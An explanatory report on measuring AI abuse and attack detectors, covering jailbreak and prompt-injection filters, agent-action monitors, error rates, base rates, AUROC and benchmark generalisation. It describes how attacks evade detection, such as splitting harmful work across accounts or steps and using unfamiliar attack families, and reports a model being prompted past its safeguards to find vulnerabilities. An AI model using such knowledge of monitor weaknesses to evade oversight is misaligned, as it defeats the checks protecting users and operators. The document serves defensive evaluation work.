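# Measuring how well AI abuse and attack detectors work, and re-testing them as threats change

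## What AI attack detectors do and how their errors are counted

Companies that offer AI models to the public also run software to find people trying to misuse them. The part of this software called a detector scores a prompt, conversation, document or account for signs of attack or abuse. A detector can be a fixed rule, a small trained classifier, or a second language model instructed to review what passes through the main model. If the score reaches a set level, called the threshold, the detector flags the item. The service may then block the item, alert a human reviewer or only keep a record.

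Detectors sometimes block legitimate customers and sometimes miss attacks. The people who run them are much more likely to learn about the wrongful blocks, because blocked customers tend to complain and attackers who get through keep quiet. Anyone responsible for a detector therefore has to decide what to record about its performance, when to re-test it as attackers change their methods, and what they can know about missed attacks when nobody knows how many attacks there were.

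### What detectors look for

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse. Filters against jailbreaks check the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's filters are versions of its Claude model that have been prompted or specially trained to detect harm. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. If a filter flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. The company detects known child-abuse images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with a database, which doesn't require interpreting the picture's content.

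Prompt injection is an attack in which outside text, such as an email, a web page or a software tool's output, contains instructions that the model follows as though the user had given them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "indirect" injection and reserves "direct" for a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, so a filter on user prompts doesn't check the text that contains the attack. Detectors for this attack check documents and tool output before the model reads them, or monitor what it does afterwards.

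How well a detector works can depend heavily on what it judges. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 detector set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). They scored each set-up by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless transcript, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On injections, detectors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, while those that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99. All the injections followed one published template, so the 0.99 may not hold for other injections.

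Some abuse shows up only across many requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring (2026)* gives the example of a user who keeps submitting near-copies of prompts that the model has already refused. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and reviews the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence operation whose individual messages look ordinary. Abuse may also be spread over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor reading one conversation at a time caught essentially every attack that stayed inside a conversation, while wrongly flagging 5% of sessions. When the attacker split the work between accounts, the same kind of monitor caught about 20%. To catch these distributed attacks, the researchers group similar requests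 from different accounts and send the suspicious groups to a language model for review.

Detectors work alongside the model's own training to refuse, and figures for the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists model refusals, system-level classifiers and later offline detection as separate layers. It reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. These percentages measure the models' refusals, not how many of the same requests a detector would have flagged.

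### The four outcomes of a decision

A detector's decision about an item has four possible outcomes. Suppose people have labelled a test set of 91,000 prompts, 1,000 as attacks and 90,000 as harmless, and a detector flags 1,800 of the 91,000.

| | Detector flags the prompt | Detector does not flag the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | Caught attack (true positive): 900 | Miss (false negative): 100 |
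| **Harmless prompt** | False alarm (false positive): 900 | Correct pass (true negative): 89,100 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 900 / (900 + 100) = 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 900 / (900 + 89,100) = 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks: 900 / (900 + 900) = 50%. The false-positive rate and precision both count the same 900 false alarms, but precision looks much worse because harmless prompts outnumber attacks ninety to one.

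These calculations depend on the labels. In unlabeled live traffic, a reviewer could work out precision by reading the 1,800 flagged prompts. But the 100 misses would be among the 89,200 unflagged prompts, which nobody would have a reason to read.

Garak is a tool that tests language models for failures. Its *Detector Quality Metrics* uses the same formulas for recall and precision, then ranks detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of the two. For the example, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.64, which is "good" on garak's scale. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out because it changes with the attack rate, the share of all items that are attacks, which is usually far higher in a test set than in real traffic. They report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. Fixing the false-positive rate is the better practice for a service whose attack rate is unknown or changing, but 10% is a loose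 ceiling. At that rate the example detector would raise up to 9,000 false alarms.

The row of the table an item belongs in also depends on what counts as an attack. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission, is classed as high-risk dual-use, and the company intends to block it until it can better tell who is asking. Flagging an honest professional tester is therefore correct under the policy, although the tester would see it as a false alarm. Brown and colleagues also had to decide what to count as an attack in their experiments. They treated practice hacking exercises as forbidden to have something realistic to detect, but said they were not arguing for refusing such exercises in general.

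Recall also depends on which attacks are counted in the denominator. Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The company describes this as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise get past the model's own training. That figure excludes attempts the model would have refused anyway, so recall over all attempts could be higher or lower.

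### Moving the threshold

The same detector can produce different pairs of error rates at different thresholds. The table shows this for the 91,000 prompts at three thresholds, on a score scale from 0 to 1. The middle row is the case worked out above.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 970 | 30 | 4,500 | 97% | 5% | 18% |
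| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 300 | 90 | 70% | 0.1% | 89% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 70 more attacks but adds 3,600 false alarms, about 51 for each extra attack caught. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much harm an attack can do and what happens after a flag. A false alarm that is only logged silently doesn't affect the user, but one that triggers a block may stop their work. Recall is nearly meaningless without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

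When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted more false positives to miss fewer harmful requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Unlike moving a detector's threshold, retraining it can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology filter and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer "fallbacks", cases where a flag sends the user's request to a less capable model. Fewer flags could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks, or both. The evidence on misses is Anthropic's check that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research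 content, which is reassuring but much less exact than the 85% figure.

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, suggests in *Input threats* revisiting thresholds as risks evolve, to balance accuracy against usability and the fatigue of staff who face too many alerts. Detectors may also see more about some users than others. OpenAI, for example, gives its monitoring systems more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Averaging recall over all accounts would hide any difference this makes.

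### Prompts, conversations, documents and accounts

Error rates depend on what the tester counts as one item. For example, a service might have ten abusive accounts that each send ten attack prompts, and 1,000 honest accounts that each send 100 harmless prompts. The detector flags 30 of the 100 attack prompts, and those 30 come from nine of the ten abusive accounts. It also flags 200 of the 100,000 harmless prompts, and those 200 come from 150 honest accounts.

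| What the tester counts | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 30 of 100 (30%) | 200 of 100,000 (0.2%) | 13% |
| Accounts with at least one flag | 9 of 10 (90%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 6% |
| Accounts with at least three flags | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 38% |

Both rows describe the same detector and the same traffic. Both rates are higher in the second row because an account has many chances to be flagged. If every harmless prompt had an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, someone who sent 100 prompts would have a chance of 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 18%, of at least one. The rate in the example is lower, at 15%, because one person's prompts resemble each other, so false alarms tend to concentrate in fewer accounts. If a single flag is enough to act against an account, the honest users most likely to be penalized are those who send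 the most prompts, which is a good reason to require repeated flags.

In practice, services score one unit and act on another. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers that the company sorts each request by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. It loses access to the model if those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a developer's product if the developer supplies an identifier for that person. Requests, users and organisations each have their own error rates.

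Published figures often mix units too. In Anthropic's early data for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions ran without any fallback. If each session had 20 prompts and each affected session had one fallback, fewer than 0.25% of prompts would have triggered one. Some of those fallbacks were presumably correct, so neither figure is a false-positive rate. Brown and colleagues measure recall per campaign, counting a campaign as caught if the monitor stops any one harmful request, but measure false positives per harmless conversation. Both choices are sensible for their purpose, but a reader must convert the two rates to a common unit before using them to calculate precision.

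For documents, the tester has to choose whether to count whole files or the pieces the model reads. A long report with one malicious paragraph counts as one attack if the unit is the file, but as one attack and 39 harmless items if the report is split into 40 pieces.

In conversations, the timing of a flag also matters. If testers check only whether a conversation was flagged, a flag raised after the damage is done still counts as a success. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a flag only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal. This window had a median length of two messages in their injection transcripts and ten in attacks that a user had split into innocent-looking steps. Every detector they tested timed its flags poorly on the split-up attacks, including those that did well when a flag anywhere in the conversation counted.

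### How new information changes an old figure

Threat intelligence is information about who attacks, how they do it and what traces they leave, gathered from investigations, incidents and other organisations. The idea comes from ordinary computer security. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists the raw material as technical traces of an attack, descriptions of attackers' tactics, alerts, reports and recommended tool settings. NIST's glossary entry *Cyber Threat Intelligence* reserves the word "intelligence" for information that someone has analysed and put in the context needed to make a decision. At an AI company, the traces might be sudden jumps in an account's activity. Anthropic compares these with normal use, checks outside data against its own systems, and watches social media and hacker forums,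 partly to find patterns that its existing detectors might miss.

Such a discovery can sharply lower a detector's measured recall. The detector in the earlier example caught 900 of 1,000 labelled attacks, a recall of 90%. Suppose an investigator then learns of a method missing from the test set, collects 250 examples from past traffic, and finds that the detector flags only 25 of them. Recall on the enlarged set is 925 / 1,250, or 74%, even though the software has not changed.

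The team's conclusion should depend on when attackers began using the method. If they had been using it all along, the 90% was already too high when it was measured, but if they started last week, it may have been right then and is now out of date. A policy change can also make the figure out of date, even with no new attackers. Anthropic notes that it may add items to its prohibited list or remove them, and either change relabels traffic that the detector has already scored.

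Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is a public example of this. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company then trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The 99% is recall on a single technique that the trainers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch a new one. Anthropic regards the exposed behaviour as routine defensive work inside its safety margin, while CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the severity of the original miss contested.

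Such change is called drift, a shift over time in attacks or ordinary use that makes past measurements of a detector wrong. Anthropic warned in a 2025 report on its safeguards that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically". Drift in harmless use gets less attention and can affect the false-positive rate as much. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks might interrupt legitimate long-running agent tasks, including work with no apparent connection to security. As more customers give agents such tasks, a false-positive rate measured on short chats will apply to a shrinking share of the activity the detector checks.

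## Mathematical analysis: why flags alone cannot reveal the misses

In the last section's labelled example, harmless prompts outnumbered attacks ninety to one. Live traffic is unlabelled, and the imbalance there is probably far greater. Short calculations show that even a good detector may then raise mostly false alarms, and that a team can't work out how many attacks the detector missed, even if it reviews every flag perfectly.

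### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the argument about false alarms for programs that search a computer network's logs for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Answering "99%" ignores how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

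Axelsson then imagined a small installation with about two dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

| False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
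| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Raising recall from 70% to 100% adds only eight percentage points to precision, while cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold raises precision from 2% to 66%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system, and that it needs a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000.

That requirement depends on how many false alarms staff will tolerate, which nobody had measured for intrusion detection. Axelsson's longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), instead cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong half the time. The calculation also assumes two intrusions a day and takes the detector's recall from tests on known attacks. Axelsson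 noted that in a large US military evaluation, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems.

### Ten million requests a day

Suppose an AI service receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of which are attacks. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless requests, so precision is 900 / 10,899, or about 8%. If there are only 100 attacks, the detector flags 90 of them along with about 10,000 harmless requests, and precision drops to 0.9% even though recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged.

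The same result is easier to see in odds. The odds that a flagged request is an attack equal the odds that any request is an attack, multiplied by recall divided by the false-positive rate. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 and the ratio of recall to false-positive rate is 900, so the odds that a flagged request is an attack are about 1 to 11. For half the flags to be real attacks, the ratio would have to be 9,999. At 90% recall, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 11,000.

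Measurements on real detectors follow this arithmetic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that a prompt-injection detector's precision falls from 89% when one item in ten is an attack to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. Most published tests use a share of attacks near the high end of that range. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that also included normal items, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

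A detector with 8% precision can still be worth using. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) compares detectors by expected cost, which weighs each kind of error by how often it happens and how much harm it does. In the example, catching 900 attacks is worth 9,999 false alarms if a missed attack does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. With 100 attacks a day, it has to do about 111 times as much harm. That condition is much easier to meet if a flag only sends the request to another model, as in Brown and colleagues' monitor, than if it blocks a customer. Axelsson based his limit on how many false alarms one security officer would tolerate, so it applies less directly where software does the first review.

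### What perfect review of every flag leaves unknown

Let *a* be the attack rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Attacks make up a share *a* of all requests, and the detector flags a share *r* of them, so flagged attacks are *a·r* of the traffic. Harmless requests make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the detector flags a share *f* of those. The share of all requests that the detector flags, *q*, is the sum:

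*q* = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

For the service above, *q* = 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001 = 0.00109, or 10,899 flags among 10 million requests.

A team that only counts flags knows *q* but not *a*, *r* or *f*. Suppose reviewers read every flagged request without error and find 900 attacks and 9,999 false alarms. The team then knows both parts of the sum, because *a·r* is 900 in 10 million and (1 − *a*)·*f* is 9,999 in 10 million, but it still has only two equations for three unknowns. If the true attack rate were twice as high and recall half as high, *a·r* would be the same.

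| Attacks that day | Attacks flagged | Misses | Recall | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 | 0 | 100% | 9,999 | 0.100% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 9,999 | 0.100% |
| 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 45% | 9,999 | 0.100% |
| 9,000 | 900 | 8,100 | 10% | 9,999 | 0.100% |

The reviewers would read the same flags in every row. From these flags alone, the number of attacks could be anything from 900, if the detector missed none, to 9,990,001, if every unflagged request was an attack. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 100% down to 0.01%. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identified", meaning that more data of the same kind cannot determine it. Reviewing a year of flags perfectly would give a more exact value for *a·r* but leave *r* as uncertain as before.

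The false-positive rate hardly changes from row to row. As long as attacks are rare, nearly all requests are harmless, so the team knows that rate's denominator well enough. A service can therefore have accurate estimates of precision and the false-positive rate without having any estimate of recall.

A high share of harmless requests in unflagged traffic also doesn't show that a detector is catching attacks. Axelsson calculated the chance that an event with no alarm is harmless and found it close to 100% whatever the detection rate. In the 10-million-request example, 99.999% of unflagged requests are harmless, compared with 99.99% if the detector were switched off.

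Medical screening has the same problem. *Newborn screening for Tyrosinemia type 1 using succinylacetone*, a review of tests for a rare inherited disease, could not calculate sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from screening programmes' reports, because nobody had followed up the babies who screened negative. It could estimate sensitivity only from studies that started with known cases, which put it at 100% based on 29 babies in total.

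Running a second detector over the unflagged requests helps, but it finds only the misses that the second detector can detect. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* analyses this problem in medical trials where people who test negative on one test are given another. The investigators never learn of a case that both tests miss unless the disease becomes apparent later, so they leave it out of the denominator. Suppose the AI service's second detector finds 60 more attacks. The first detector's recall then appears to be 900 / 960, or 94%, but if there were really 2,000 attacks, its true recall would still be 45%.

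Reviewed flags can show which of two detectors catches more attacks. If both run over the same traffic and reviewers confirm 900 attacks from the first and 720 from the second, the first detector's recall is 1.25 times the second's, because the unknown total number of attacks cancels out. The recalls themselves remain unknown. They would be 90% and 72% if the traffic contained 1,000 attacks, but 9% and 7.2% if it contained 10,000.

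Dividing the 900 confirmed attacks by a benchmark recall of 90% would give an estimated total of 1,000, but this assumes that the detector catches the same share of attacks in live traffic as on the benchmark. To check that assumption, the team needs data beyond the flagged requests, such as labels for a random sample of unflagged requests.

### Why a change in flags has several explanations

Suppose the number of confirmed attacks falls from 900 a day to 450. Half the attackers may have given up. Or there may still be 1,000 attacks a day, with recall down from 90% to 45% because attackers have found a method that the detector doesn't recognise. The count is 450 in both cases, so it can't show whether the detector is failing. A steady count doesn't rule out failure either, since attacks could double while recall halves.

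If nobody reviews the flags, a change in their number could also come from changes in harmless traffic. A rise of 1,000 flags a day could come from about 1,100 extra attacks, or from a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. Even if false alarms were independent of each other, their daily number would typically vary by about 100 around the average of 10,000. A fall in recall from 90% to 80% removes 100 flags, so on a chart of total flags it would look like ordinary daily variation.

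Cárdenas and colleagues point out that attackers can deliberately influence all three unknowns: they choose how often to attack, can invent attacks that the detector misses, and may be able to send harmless-looking material that sets off false alarms.

### Which measures depend on the attack rate

Recall is calculated only from attacks and the false-positive rate only from harmless items, so neither depends on the proportion of attacks. Nor does AUROC, the measure Pramod and colleagues used to compare detectors, which is the chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless item. Precision, F1 and accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) combine the two groups, so they change with the attack rate. The table shows results for the same detector on a test set in which half the items are attacks and on the two versions of the AI service.

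| Measure | Half of items are attacks | 1,000 attacks in 10 million | 100 attacks in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the least useful of these for rare attacks. With 1,000 attacks in 10 million requests, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.99%, higher than the real detector's 99.90%. Reporting precision as well doesn't always expose the problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, De Carli's university lecture on Axelsson's argument, gives the example of a detector that flags one of 100 malicious objects and none of 900 harmless ones. Its accuracy is about 90% and its precision is 100%, although it misses 99 malicious objects. Its F1 score of about 0.02 does reveal the failure.

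Recall and the false-positive rate are independent of the attack rate only if the kinds of attack and harmless item stay the same. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless agent sessions, but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions chosen to be difficult to classify. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. A published false-positive rate is therefore of little use without a description of the harmless items used to measure it.

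### What AUROC hides

A ROC curve plots a detector's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC weights all false-positive rates equally, from 0% to 100%. A service with 10 million requests a day can probably use only the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, which is a thousandth of the curve's width and can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

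A high AUROC can be misleading. In an extreme case, a detector could score 1% of harmless requests above every attack and the other 99% below every attack. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but the service would have to accept about 100,000 false alarms a day before the detector caught a single attack.

Real detectors can come close to this. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read signals inside a language model, such as its activations, on twelve families of jailbreaks. They added a simple baseline that measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is. For each detector they set the threshold by a false-positive budget, the largest share of harmless prompts that it should flag. These are the averages over the twelve families for one of the four language models, Llama-2:

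| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 5% budget | Recall at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 71% | 36% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 70% | 22% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57% | 13% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 49% | 8% |
| Perplexity baseline | 0.574 | 25% | 17% |

The perplexity baseline is barely better than guessing by AUROC. At the 1% budget, it catches more than MTK or HiddenDetect because it is very good at detecting a few families whose prompts contain strange strings. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt some of the detectors, so they caution against treating their figures as a ranking. The disagreement between the columns is still good evidence that choosing a detector by AUROC can give the wrong choice for a service with a tight budget.

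Averages also hide failures on whole families of attack. On another model, Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family but caught only 0.2% of it at a 5% false-positive rate. For the same family on Llama-2, recall rose from 11% to 100% when the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, because nearly all those attacks had scores just below the threshold.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

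The most direct remedy is to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, as Pramod and colleagues did, but to choose a rate the service can tolerate, so that the result describes a threshold someone might use. The tester collects scores for a large set of harmless items, sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them exceed it, and calculates the share of attacks that exceed it.

*PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, Meta's prompt-injection detector. At its default threshold, PromptGuard caught 23% of injections with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1.0% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced recall to 13%. With 1,000 attacks among 10 million requests, that would mean about 130 caught attacks and 100,000 false alarms, so even a 1% false-positive rate is very high for a large service.

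Measuring recall at much lower false-positive rates takes a lot of harmless data. In one of Abbasi and colleagues' tests, a detector flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its actual false-positive rate could still be 0.4%. At that rate, precision could be as low as 77% when 2% of sessions are attacks, rather than the 100% the test suggests. As a rule of thumb, a detector has to pass about 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm for a tester to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.01%.

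The threshold also has to be chosen before the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets it on the same harmless items used for scoring, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. A service must set its threshold on earlier traffic, which may differ from what comes next, so the real false-positive rate can exceed the budget.

### Precision-recall and B-ROC curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. It shows directly how much of the reviewers' time would be wasted, but it is valid for only one attack rate. A curve from a test set that is half attacks is a poor guide to performance on a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recalculated the area under the curve for specific attack rates. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, the area was 0.52 at an attack rate of 10%, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at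 1%. They also report AUROC, partly because other researchers have questioned the general preference for precision-recall measures when attacks are rare.

B-ROC curves handle an unknown attack rate by drawing one curve for each plausible rate. Cárdenas and colleagues first proposed plotting several such curves on a graph of recall against precision. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, then replaced precision with its complement, the share of flags that are false alarms, and named the result B-ROC. They argued that people find very small false-positive rates hard to judge. It isn't obvious how much better 0.1% is than 0.5%. In the example with 1,000 attacks and 90% recall, those rates mean that 92% and 98% of flags are wrong, which is easier to understand.

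The next table does the same for three thresholds of an invented detector on the 10-million-request service. Plotting each of the last three columns against recall gives one B-ROC curve.

| Recall | False-positive rate | False share of flags, 10,000 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | 12% | 59% | 93% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 53% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 97% | 1% | 91% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

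A team that believes it has somewhere between 100 and 10,000 attacks a day can use B-ROC curves to see how each threshold would perform across that range. The attack rates are assumed and the recall figures come from labelled attacks, so the curves don't help the team find the actual attack rate.

Cárdenas and Baras also asked what an operator can guarantee if attackers choose the attack rate. Their example detector has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 50%. An operator who responds to four-fifths of the alarms, chosen at random, will misjudge 40% of events at any attack rate, so attackers gain nothing by changing the rate. This guarantee assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and the operator still needs to know the detector's recall.

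### The case for AUROC

AUROC is useful because it doesn't depend on thresholds, costs or attack rates, which can all change after a test and differ between services. Cárdenas and colleagues based their analysis on ROC curves for this reason, since the curve describes how well a detector separates attacks from harmless activity, however the operator later uses it. Two research groups can compare AUROC on the same data without first agreeing on how many false positives are acceptable.

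AUROC also helps explain a low recall. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.09 for one family of jailbreaks, so it usually scored those attacks below harmless prompts. No sensible threshold could fix that, so the detector needs different signals or training. MTK on Llama-2 also caught few attacks from that family, but its AUROC there was 0.942, and a slightly lower threshold would have caught them all. Tehabsim and colleagues keep AUROC as a second measure beside recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

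On small test sets, AUROC is usually steadier than recall at a fixed false-positive rate. With 500 harmless prompts, a 1% limit allows five false alarms, so a few unusual prompts can move the threshold and change recall a great deal. AUROC uses the scores of all 500, so it is a reasonable way to compare early designs before a team has enough harmless traffic to measure the false-positive rates it will need in use.

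## Benchmark experiments: detectors facing unfamiliar attacks

Recall can't be measured from flags alone, so most published recall figures come from benchmarks, which are collections of attacks and harmless items that people have already labelled. The labels let a tester count every attack the detector misses. But real attackers don't take their prompts from the benchmark, so its recall figure is useful only if it holds for attacks unlike those the detector learned from. Several experiments published in 2026 tested detectors on such unfamiliar attacks, and recall often fell sharply.

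### Leaving out a whole dataset

Testers usually pool several datasets, shuffle the items, train a detector on most of them and test it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the shuffled items into five parts and use each part once as the test set, training on the other four. The detector trains on items from the same datasets as the test items, though never on the test items themselves. Items in the same dataset often share a writer, a template or a layout.

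Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this helps, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them attacks. The detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt. Fomin compared cross-validation with a leave-one-dataset-out test, which has five steps:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
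3. Score every item in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for each dataset, training a new detector each time.
5. Pool the scores and calculate AUROC.

Fomin merged one very small dataset into another with the same task, leaving 17 datasets to hold out one at a time. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under the leave-one-dataset-out test, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. The chance that a randomly chosen harmless item scores higher than a randomly chosen attack therefore rose from about 0.4% to about 9%. Across the four language models in the main comparison, the difference in AUROC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

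Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless items, so AUROC can't be calculated for each of them separately and Fomin had to pool the scores. Scores from separately trained detectors may not be directly comparable, which could account for some of the drop. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, also fell. The table covers the six datasets that come with an official test portion.

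| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attacks only) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails only) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it equals recall. The miss rate there rose from 0.5% to about 21%. Enron contains only harmless emails, and the false-positive rate there rose from 0.8% to about 17%. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little, but sampling is unlikely to explain gaps of 15 to 25 points.

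An unfamiliar dataset may still contain a familiar kind of attack, so Fomin also left whole categories out of training. For plainly harmful requests, accuracy was 71% when one dataset was left out and 45% when both datasets of that kind were left out. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category changed accuracy by only about one point. The leave-one-dataset-out test can therefore overstate how well a detector will handle a new kind of attack. It can also understate performance if the left-out dataset is less like real traffic than the others.

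### Why ordinary splits flatter a detector

A detector can score well on an ordinary train-test split by learning to recognise datasets. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless, the detector can pass anything that looks like an Enron email without learning what an attack is. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset an item came from, using the same activations as the detector. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

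A detector can therefore use the shortcut, but that doesn't prove the shortcut causes the drop. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, results hardly changed, because other features carried similar information. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, also failed to close the gap.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it changes the training data and keeps the classifier the same. It tests probes on "clean twins", harmless counterparts of conversations that contain an attack. A probe trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of the twins. Training with clean twins cut this to 17%, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. In applications missing from the training data, the same method reduced false alarms on twins from 57%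 to 22%, so the benefit carried over only in part.

Released detectors have the same weakness. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares fifteen of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. One, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent using tools such as a calendar or a bank account. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The BIPIA test used different attack texts, but they came from the same source and were planted in the same kinds of document.

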